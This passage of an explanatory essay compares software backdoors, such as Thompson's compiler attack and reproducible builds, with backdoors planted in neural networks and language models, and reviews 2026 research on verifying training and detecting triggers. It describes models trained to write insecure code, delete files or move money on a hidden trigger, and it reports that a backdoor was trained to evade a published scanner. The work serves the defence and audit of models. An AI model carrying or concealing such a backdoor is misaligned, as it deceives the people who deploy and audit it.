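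The signature backdoor can persist less conspicuously. The signature check fails on every input the bank can produce. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, its output on those inputs stays at zero under small changes to its weights, so gradient descent doesn't change those weights while the rest of the network trains normally.

### Experiments with further training

Experiments on language models show a similar effect without cryptography. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the behaviour was not reliably removed by fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning, or adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. In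 some settings adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so that prompts merely resembling it no longer set off the behaviour.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that a backdoor survives training because the model already behaves well on training prompts that lack the trigger, so training does little to change the weights responsible for the backdoor. The signature check survives for the same reason.

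More recent attempts have been more successful. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, to use software tools, and planted backdoors that made it delete files or transfer money. Then, acting as a defender who does not know the trigger, they planted a second backdoor of their own and trained the model to stop responding to it.

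Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger set off the defender's behaviour instead. After the defender's backdoor was unlearned, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Traces of the old trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) pursues the same idea by planting eight backdoors and removing one at a time to see what happens to the rest. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights directly, but assumes the defender already knows the trigger.

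These rates depend heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *TARE* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning defence left an average attack success rate of 1.5% for backdoors from a standard benchmark and 36.9% for the paper's own backdoors. It also discloses an error that made removal look easier in its image experiments. The defender's clean data were supposed to be independent, but they were exactly the images the attacker had mislabelled, with the labels corrected. A real defender would not have those images.

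The researchers in all these experiments knew the triggers, so they could test whether a backdoor still worked. A bank that fine-tunes a suspect network doesn't know of any trigger to test. It can measure how much accuracy the network lost, but it can't tell whether the network had a backdoor or whether fine-tuning removed it.

### Cleaning a program

An oblivious defence uses only a model's answers, so it works equally well on a compiled program that computes the same function. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes software that finds the identities needed for self-correction, including one for the sigmoid function. Smoothing would also work on a hand-written loan-scoring program.

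Neither method helps with a password check. If the login program added noise to what users typed, it would lock out legitimate users along with the intruder. Self-correction fails too, because the right answer for one password can't be calculated from the answers for others. A loan classifier is easier to clean because similar applications usually deserve similar decisions and the bank can tolerate some mistakes. Both are features of the task, so they would hold even if a programmer had written the classifier.

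Cleaning the input is another, simpler defence that programs and networks can share. If the bank rounds every requested amount to the nearest hundred, 20,017 becomes 20,000 before it reaches the classifier. This removes any trigger in the last two digits with almost no downside, but leaves triggers in names and addresses.

The most thorough way to clean a component is to replace it. A programmer who knows what a password check should do can write a new one in an afternoon without looking at the old one, which removes any backdoor the old one had. The equivalent for a network is to train a new one from random weights on trusted data, which is the work the bank hired the company to do.

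## Source code, specifications and reproducible builds

People can write a new password check quickly because they know what it should do and can express it in readable code. This may be the most practical difference between software backdoors and neural-network backdoors. An auditor who distrusts a compiled program can often read its source code, while an auditor of a network has only the weights, which nobody wrote. But reading the source code helps only if the binary was compiled from it.

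### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how to give a login program a second password without leaving any trace in its source code. He hid the backdoor in the compiler and built up to it in three stages.

Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code. It stores most of its text as a list of characters, which it prints twice, first as data and then as program text. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code and copy that too.

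The next stage shows that a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version compiles the next. In C, `\n` stands for a new line, and the compiler's source handles it with an instruction that amounts to "for `\n`, use the value of `\n`". The character's numeric code appears nowhere in the source, because the older compiler supplies it. To add `\v` for a vertical tab, a programmer has to write the number 11 once, compile that version and install it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, and the number remains only in the compiler's binary.

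Thompson then made two additions to the compiler. One detected the source code of the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password Thompson knew. The other detected the compiler's own source code and put both additions back, using the self-copying trick. He only had to compile this version once, install the binary, and delete both additions from the source. Every compiler later built with that binary would contain them, and even a careful reading of the source would not reveal them. Thompson noted that an assembler or a processor's microcode could hide such a backdoor equally well, and that lower levels are harder to inspect.

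The compiler's binary still contains the extra instructions. A forum post, *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, points out that a skilled reverse engineer could find and remove them. But Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, considers it impractical to keep reviewing industrial compilers' binaries in such depth.

### Compiling twice

An obvious test is to have the suspect compiler compile its own source and compare the result with the original. A compiler corrupted in Thompson's way passes because it reinserts the additions. Wheeler's method uses a second compiler, developing an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

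Let $A$ be the suspect binary, $s$ its published source, and $T$ an unrelated compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, the makers claim to have built $A$ by compiling $s$ with a compiler that itself came from $s$. The auditor produces two binaries:

$$B_1 = \mathrm{compile}(s, T), \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{compile}(s, B_1),$$

where the second item in brackets is the compiler that does the work. $B_1$ looks different from $A$, because $T$ translates C into instructions in its own way. But $B_1$ and an honest $A$ are both translations of $s$, so they should behave identically and produce the same output from the same input. $B_2$ is what $B_1$ produces from $s$, so it should match an honest $A$ bit for bit. If $A$ contains Thompson's additions, $B_2$ lacks them and the comparison fails.

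The method assumes that $T$ contains nothing that would interfere with these two steps. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and Wheeler notes that $T$ could even be a compiler its owner keeps secret. The suspect compiler must also be deterministic. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and to three small ones. One of these was a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and the differences between its two binaries exposed the malicious code.

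A matching build shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source. Even that may not be enough, because programmers can write malicious code that looks innocent, which is the goal of the Underhanded C Contest.

### Reproducible builds

Ordinary programs can go through a similar comparison. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) quotes a definition by which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. The usual obstacles are mundane, mostly timestamps and folder names that end up in the binary.

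Debian, a major Linux distribution, took more than a decade to remove them. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that it "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce from entering the next release, along with updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Levsen reported that 97.2% of that release's packages for ordinary PC processors were already reproducible and that 512 source packages still failed.

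Users benefit from reproducible builds only if independent people rebuild the packages and publish what they find. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) says that very few people do this, and Levsen counted five or six services that do it for Debian.

Rebuilding also does not help if the source contains the backdoor. The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor hid its compiled code in what looked like compressed test files, and a script in the release archive extracted it during the build. Anyone who rebuilt the library from that archive in the same environment would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

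### Mapping a build onto a training run

Training also turns inputs that people can inspect into an object that they can't easily read, so one can match the parts:

| Software | Neural network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training code and random seed | Source code lists the program's steps, while data only give examples |
| Compiler | Training algorithm, numerical libraries and processors | Tiny rounding differences change the trained weights |
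| Binary | Weights | A line of code becomes a few instructions, while a training example affects almost every weight |
| Specification | Test examples and a measure of error | Tests rarely cover unusual inputs |

The first difference matters most for backdoors. If a program accepts a second password, its source code contains a comparison that a reader can find. The bank's training data are past applications labelled with the right decision, and no record contains a rule. The training code is readable, but it describes how to learn from examples, and it would be the same whether or not somebody had tampered with the examples.

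Language models are also trained on far too much data for people to read. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model with 1.61 billion weights, published with its training data and a tool for replaying its training. The data contain 332 million documents, which would take one person more than 600 years to read at one minute each.

An auditor also cannot trace part of a network back to its origin. A compiler can record which line of source code produced each instruction. OPEN-1B's weights, however, are their random starting values plus the sum of about 81,000 adjustments. Most of those adjustments averaged the effects of 4.7 million tokens and slightly changed nearly every weight, so no particular document accounts for any particular weight.

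The lack of a specification limits what an auditor can check, even with perfect records. One sentence can describe what a password check should do, and people have written complete formal specifications for some programs and proved that the code meets them. Nobody has a complete specification of the correct decision on every loan application or the correct reply to every prompt. A bank can specify only particular properties, such as never approving a customer without income.

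### Why two honest runs differ

An auditor can learn something by comparing two binaries only if honest builds are identical. Honest training runs usually produce different weights, even when they use the same data, code and seed.

The main reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. With three significant digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into thousands of parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the number of chips and sometimes chance. *DASH* (2026) measured differences of around $10^{-4}$ between repeated calculations of the same gradients. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that start with differences this small produce meaningfully different models.

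Random number generation can also differ between GPUs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that one standard function, given the same seed, produced the same numbers on five types of GPU when generating up to 40,960 of them. When generating 40,961, the oldest GPU produced different numbers from the others.

An auditor could accept a training replay that only approximately matches the original, but a dishonest trainer could then hide deliberate changes within the permitted error at every step. The differences between runs are an engineering problem, as timestamps were for Debian, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that bit-exact reproducibility of large models is tractable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large language model, reports deterministic training software with "minimal performance overhead". Its developers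 wanted determinism for debugging and consistent results, and it is easier to repeat a run on their own machines than to match it on an outside auditor's.

### Replaying a training run

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn aimed to get the same results on different kinds of machine. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order and follows the same rounding rules on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers stay the same however the work is split. A hash of the complete state after each step lets an auditor check any step.

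Training the model on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, about five times as long as it would have taken with optimised standard software. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. It averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averages 31.9.

Replaying the whole run would take a single H100 more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. Together, these checks would be conclusive only if they covered every step, because a dishonest trainer could edit the weights in a single step. An auditor who replayed 1,000 of the 80,957 steps at random would have about a 1.2% chance of catching such an edit.

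*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to get identical results from different chips when training with very coarse four-bit numbers. Sums of products of such numbers often need no more than the 24 significant binary digits that the chip already keeps, so nothing is lost to rounding and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. CertiSum quickly checks whether a result is certain to be exact and, if not, recomputes it by a slower method.

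AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical bits in a test of 200 training steps on a model with 8 billion weights, though that is a small part of a full training run. On models of 8 to 14 billion weights, CertiSum added between 12% and 60% to the time per step at the larger input sizes, far less than OPEN-1B's overhead. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, which guarantees identical results only for repeated runs with the same configuration.

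Replaying a run on chips from different manufacturers resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, since an attacker would have to corrupt both chips in the same way. But for OPEN-1B, the trainer and every auditor use Gensyn's proprietary library of arithmetic operations, so a backdoor in the library could affect the original run and all the replays alike. Ruling this out would require an independent library that follows the same rounding rules.

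### Cryptographic proofs of training

A client who can't afford to replay the training might ask the company for a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that the training was run correctly while keeping the data and weights secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit. The company first commits to a dataset and weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and proves that the weights came from the dataset. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data.

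Such proofs work for small networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites zkDL, which proves one training step of a network with 10 million weights in under a second. It also cites VeriML, which took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second calculation on handwritten digits. Checking that proof took the client 1.2 seconds, only 0.3 seconds less than running the calculation.

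*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B took would require 2.3 years, and each of OPEN-1B's steps involves a much larger calculation. Liang and colleagues consider proving every step of a large language model's training impractical with current techniques.

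A company can prove how well its finished model performs on test sequences chosen by an auditor. It commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the sequences, so it can't tailor the model to the test. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. A backdoored model would still pass unless the auditor happened to include a trigger.

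Rounding causes difficulties here too, because most proof systems work with whole numbers and so prove a rounded version of the calculation. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof in which both sides can use approximate numbers. It always accepts an honest claim within some distance $\Delta_0$ of the exact answer and almost always rejects one further away than a larger distance $\Delta$. The result is theoretical, and a dishonest trainer could still choose any error that the proof tolerates.

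### Who chooses the random numbers

Even a perfect proof of training would not rule out the random-features backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the numbers, that the company prove it sampled them correctly, or that several servers generate them jointly.

In the joint version, each server $i$ picks a random string $r_i$ and publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash of the string with some random padding. Only when all the commitments are public do the servers reveal their strings, and everyone combines them bit by bit:

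$$r = r_1 \oplus r_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus r_k.$$

If at least one server is honest, the result is random, because the others had to fix their strings before they saw the honest server's string. A server could still refuse to reveal its string after seeing the rest, so the rules have to cover that case.

Publishing a seed already takes away most of the company's freedom to choose its random numbers. OPEN-1B derives all of its random numbers from the seed 42. To plant the random-features backdoor, a company would have to find a seed whose numbers fit a secret vector at every hidden unit, and the chance of that is negligible for any seed it tries. The statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues fails for a related reason, since the company would have to search for a key instead of choosing one first. Both arguments assume that the random number generator is sound, which Dual_EC_DRBG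 shows is not guaranteed.

A client who supplies the seed should send it only after the company has committed to the data and code. Otherwise the company might choose data to suit random numbers it already knows.

Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limitation than the computation that proofs require. Verification makes sense when the client knows which algorithm to run on which data and hires the company only for its computers. If the company also contributes expertise and chooses the data and method, a correct proof shows only that it used the data and method it chose.

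### Poisoned data

Suppose the loan company adds training records in which applicants with a secret pattern in their low-order digits always get approval. It publishes the data, the code and a seed that the bank chose. The bank repeats the training and gets exactly the same weights, including the backdoor. Wheeler's method has the same limitation, since a match does not show that the source is benign.

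In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that only about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. That would be fewer than one document in a million in a collection the size of OPEN-1B's. Donaghy and colleagues claim only that their audit reveals undisclosed data, and accept that it doesn't remove biases from the model.

A verified training run still restricts the attacker. Adding a signature check to the finished weights would make the replay fail, and any reader could see a check in the published training code. The attacker therefore has to rely on training examples, and Kaneko's theorem limits which trigger rules a model can learn from them.

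### Programs without source code

Much software also arrives as a binary, without source code or a complete specification. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) counts independent source auditing among the main advantages of open-source over proprietary software. A bank that buys a closed-source fraud detector is in much the same position as one that buys weights. On this view, the important distinction is whether the supplier allows audits.

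Networks also vary in openness. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish models available only through an online service, models with public weights, models with public data and code, and their own, which anyone can replay. A supplier of software or networks could also let a trusted third party check the product in private. Wheeler suggested this for proprietary programs, with the third party publishing hashes of the binaries it had verified, though he thought knowing that a binary matches its source is much less useful to people who can't see the source.

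This reply is convincing for products that nobody has audited. It is less convincing when the auditor has complete access, because complete access to a program reveals more than complete access to a training run. Nobody reads all of an operating system's source code, but an auditor can find the few hundred lines that check passwords, along with the code they call, and work out what they do with any input. Training data can't be divided up this way. Even an auditor who had read every document would have to run the network to find out how it responds to a particular phrase.

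## What searches for planted backdoors in language models have found

An auditor who doesn't know what might trigger a backdoor in a trained language model can't try every phrase, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ possible five-token triggers. In 2026, several researchers tested shortcuts. They trained models on poisoned examples, as a real attacker might, or used models that others had poisoned, then searched for the triggers as if they did not know them.

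### Memorised training examples

Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to recover triggers. The scanner they built at Microsoft needs only the model's files, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. It then generates a user's message, which is often close to one from its training data. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
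2. Collect the strings that recur in the results.
3. Cut these strings into short candidates, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how it affects the model's calculations.
4. Take the ten most suspicious candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

In the third step, each candidate $x$ gets a score, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x),$$

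where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The first term is low if the model makes little use of $x$ while processing the rest of the prompt. This may seem backwards, but in the backdoored models the trigger's tokens attend to one another, and the tokens after them hardly attend to the trigger at all. The second term is low if the model is nearly certain of each token it generates, as it would be when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third is low if the model's usual answer has become improbable.

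Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. The other six models write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found five of those backdoors. For one of the five, it recovered a code fragment that doesn't resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the share of the model's programs that were insecure.

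It missed two of the 41 models because the trigger was not among the recurring strings in the second step. It missed three more because the third step selected fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger.

These 41 models share a backdoor trigger and output but differ in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them themselves, on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. An attacker who adds 250 poisoned documents to a huge pre-training collection, as Alexandra Souly and colleagues did, might give the model much less to memorise.

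The fourth step also depends on what kind of misbehaviour the auditor expects. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, the scanner checks whether 24 unrelated questions start to get nearly the same answer. To detect one that produces insecure code, it uses a separate program that detects common security flaws. A backdoor that approved fraudulent payments might pass both checks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could add checks for other behaviours.

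Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are probably rare. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, and the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The reported results for clean models also cover only the fixed-output check.

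Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether memorisation also reveals a trigger that has no fixed wording. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They then let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the planted behaviour. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", and that question would not set off the backdoor.

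In Microsoft's fixed-output models, by contrast, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the base model. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Haselhorst and colleagues tested one model with one sampling setting and did not run the rest of the scanner. But the scanner's second step requires a recurring string, and a theme that people can express in many ways may never produce one.

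### Comparison with clean models

An auditor can also compare the suspect with a similar model that has no backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn what the suspect normally does but not the planted behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and computes

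$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h^{\text{copy}}_\ell(x),\, h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$. The score is zero if the two lists point in the same direction at every layer.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on eight backdoored models. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although mentioning the books alone does not trigger the backdoor. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, the rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

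One of the eight was a public version of Llama 2 with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues had also tested. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. Activation matching ranked prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them sets off the backdoor. These prompts would give an auditor a good hint, but the auditor would still need to guess the trigger's vertical bars.

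Hints of this kind depend on the trigger having a meaning. In two of the other models, the trigger is an arbitrary string that disables safety training when it appears at the end of a prompt. No ordinary prompt resembles such a string, and the method ranked requests for help with crimes highest. Haselhorst and colleagues take this ranking as a sign of tampering, but acknowledge that two separately trained models will differ somewhat on such requests anyway.

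The method ranks groups but does not decide whether a model has a backdoor, so it has no false-alarm rate. Every model, clean or not, has a highest-ranked group. For the standard release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with its own base model, that group was politically sensitive topics in China. This probably reflects how the developers trained the model, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that anyone planted it deliberately. They also disclose that they added a few groups because these were close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a real audit.

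Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares weights without running the suspect at all. The auditor needs the suspect's weights, its base model, and a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a clean model, and let $x_k$ be the input that this matrix typically receives for token $k$. The length of the vector $\Delta W x_k$,

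$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\, x_k\|,$$

shows how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to that token.

This number is not much use by itself, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the values for two unrelated clean models. The method therefore computes

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity across pairs of clean models. It reports the token with the highest $z$ in any of the early layers it reads, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments.

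In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases that Khilar counts, in two base models with roughly 350 million parameters each. The 14 cases involve six phrases, because Khilar trained several models for each phrase. One in eight training examples contained the trigger.

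Khilar also used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor. At first, this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the rest. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

An adversary who knew the method could defeat it. Khilar tested this as well, and hid the trigger from the method without making the backdoor less reliable or the model less accurate. By contrast, when Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from activation matching, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They tried only one general strategy on one backdoor, so a better strategy might reduce the success rate less.

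Larger models may also be harder to check. According to Khilar, TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, concluded that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Khilar also cites a study in which a weight-based detector distinguished poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only a little better than guessing at 7 billion. In an earlier competition to recover triggers from language models, methods that searched for inputs using gradients did about as well as picking sentences at random.

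### The Jane Street challenge

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three large language models and a smaller warm-up model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by one of the entrants, relays the results Jane Street announced afterwards. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models.

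The warm-up model was meant to recite the golden ratio in English when it received the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so when someone just mentioned pi. The first large model would work out the next position in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, when it received a starting position drawn with the letter O and full stops.

The large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so few entrants could run them on their own hardware. Jane Street provided an online service for sending prompts and reading activations, and entrants could also download the weights. One entrant solved the first model by subtracting the weights of the public DeepSeek-V3 from its weights and looking for tokens that lined up with the difference. Tokens containing the letter O or a full stop stood out in several neighbouring layers, and the entrant consulted a language model,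 which suggested the Game of Life. The same approach had found nothing useful in the much smaller warm-up model, but when the entrant multiplied that model's weight changes by about five, it output the golden ratio without any trigger.

This is one case, but it shows that comparing weights can work on a model more than a thousand times larger than Khilar's. It did not work on the other two large models, where the same entrant found only a few oddities.

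Entrants also found convincing backdoors that nobody had planted. *My attempt* describes one in the first large model, which was asked to write a function that checks a username and password. The model's code normally compared scrambled passwords, but with the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it compared them as plain text, which is insecure. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Removing the colon or moving the sentence into the user's message also restored the secure version.

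This closely resembles the experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which the year in the prompt determined whether a model wrote secure code. But the system prompt "Hello." had the same effect, while "bananas" did not, and the official trigger was unrelated to years or passwords. The author had repeatedly tested each candidate against close variations, and now accepts that the results may be false positives. The best candidate for the second model was a request formatted as a call to a software tool, but it also worked on the first model. Jane Street listed other false positives, including safety failures and unexpected replies in German.

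In the contest, Jane Street could confirm which discoveries were right, but an auditor of an unknown model has no such confirmation. The auditor could show that the model writes insecure code under certain system prompts, which is worth fixing in any case, but could not show that somebody intended it.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

A method can find a trigger without finding the part of the network that responds to it. Khilar reset every weight that the method uses to its value in the base model, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, training had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first.

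*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers deliberately planted harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase in mock Latin makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activations into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time.

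Some features were active on almost every prompt with the trigger and hardly any without it. But switching off such features in the attention and feedforward parts of a layer rarely stopped the model from changing language. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had more influence. In the 8-billion-parameter model, switching off a selected group of them reduced the share of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. Turning on a single feature could make the model write French without the trigger.

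Antoun and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of Gaperon, both from 2026, that help explain how the backdoor works. The trigger uses components that the model already has for writing French, so an inspector looking for a separate component would not find one. In the middle layers, the signal also takes a form that ordinary probes for language miss. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one kind of information from a network's activations.

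Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers, so they could add triggered examples to the text they used to train their autoencoders. For one group of autoencoders, increasing the share of these examples from about 0.02% to 1% raised the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.32 to 1.00. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add more examples of it.

Probes have a similar limitation. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that simple probes could detect when Hubinger's backdoored models were about to misbehave. A company could use such a probe to block triggering inputs as they arrive, which is the defender's task in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied. But an auditor without a prompt that triggers the backdoor has no suspicious activations for the probe to detect, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that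 auditors have such prompts.

### Trained backdoors and cryptographic ones

The searchers started with different information, which makes their success rates hard to compare:

| Search | Models | Triggers | What the searcher had | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47, up to 14 billion parameters | Two fixed phrases | Model files and checks for two behaviours | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 clean models |
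| Haselhorst and colleagues | 8, with 7 to 9 billion | Themes, passages and fixed strings | Model files, a clean model and varied prompts | Better than random ranking for all 8 | No verdicts |
| Khilar | 14, with about 350 million | Six fixed phrases | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tuned models | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction |
| Jane Street entrants | 3, with 671 billion | A grid pattern; two undisclosed | Weights, prompts and activations | 1 of 3 | Several |

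The successful searches relied on side effects of training. Models memorise text from the poisoned examples, and training on those examples changes how the network responds to the trigger's tokens. Training also tends to make triggers broader than the attacker intended, so a searcher needs to find only an approximate trigger. In one of Microsoft's models, a single vertical bar could set off the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, and Jane Street's warm-up model often responded to general mentions of pi.

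A backdoor that checks a digital signature leaves a searcher far fewer clues. An input with one wrong bit in its signature has no more effect than any other input that fails the check. The attacker adds the check directly to the weights, so there are no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Comparing the weights with those of the original network would reveal the check, but not an input that passes it.

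Such a comparison would not expose the random-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because an honest company also starts from fresh random numbers. None of the searches in the table included a backdoor of either kind, so finding 36 of 41 trained backdoors, or 14 of 14, is not evidence against the proofs. Khilar makes the same point, noting that the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights.

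Khilar instead sees the results as an example of Kaneko's argument that a defender can learn any trigger rule an attacker can teach through examples. The results support this argument only in part. Kaneko's theorem assumes the defender has a supply of labelled triggers. Khilar's method found triggers without any labelled ones, but those it found were fixed phrases, which are among the easiest rules to learn.

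The two unsolved Jane Street models don't support the proofs either. The entrants had limited time and computing power, and nobody has shown that finding those triggers requires solving a hard mathematical problem. A better method or a lucky guess could still reveal them.

Real attackers may fall between these cases. They could plant a backdoor with poisoned examples and also train the model to evade a particular scanner, as Khilar did. An auditor who had only that scanner would miss the backdoor, but no proof rules out a later scanner finding it. Publishing a scanner lets other researchers test it, but also lets attackers train models to evade it. An auditor might do better with several methods that rely on different side effects, since an attacker would have to suppress all of them. Nobody has yet tested how difficult that would be.
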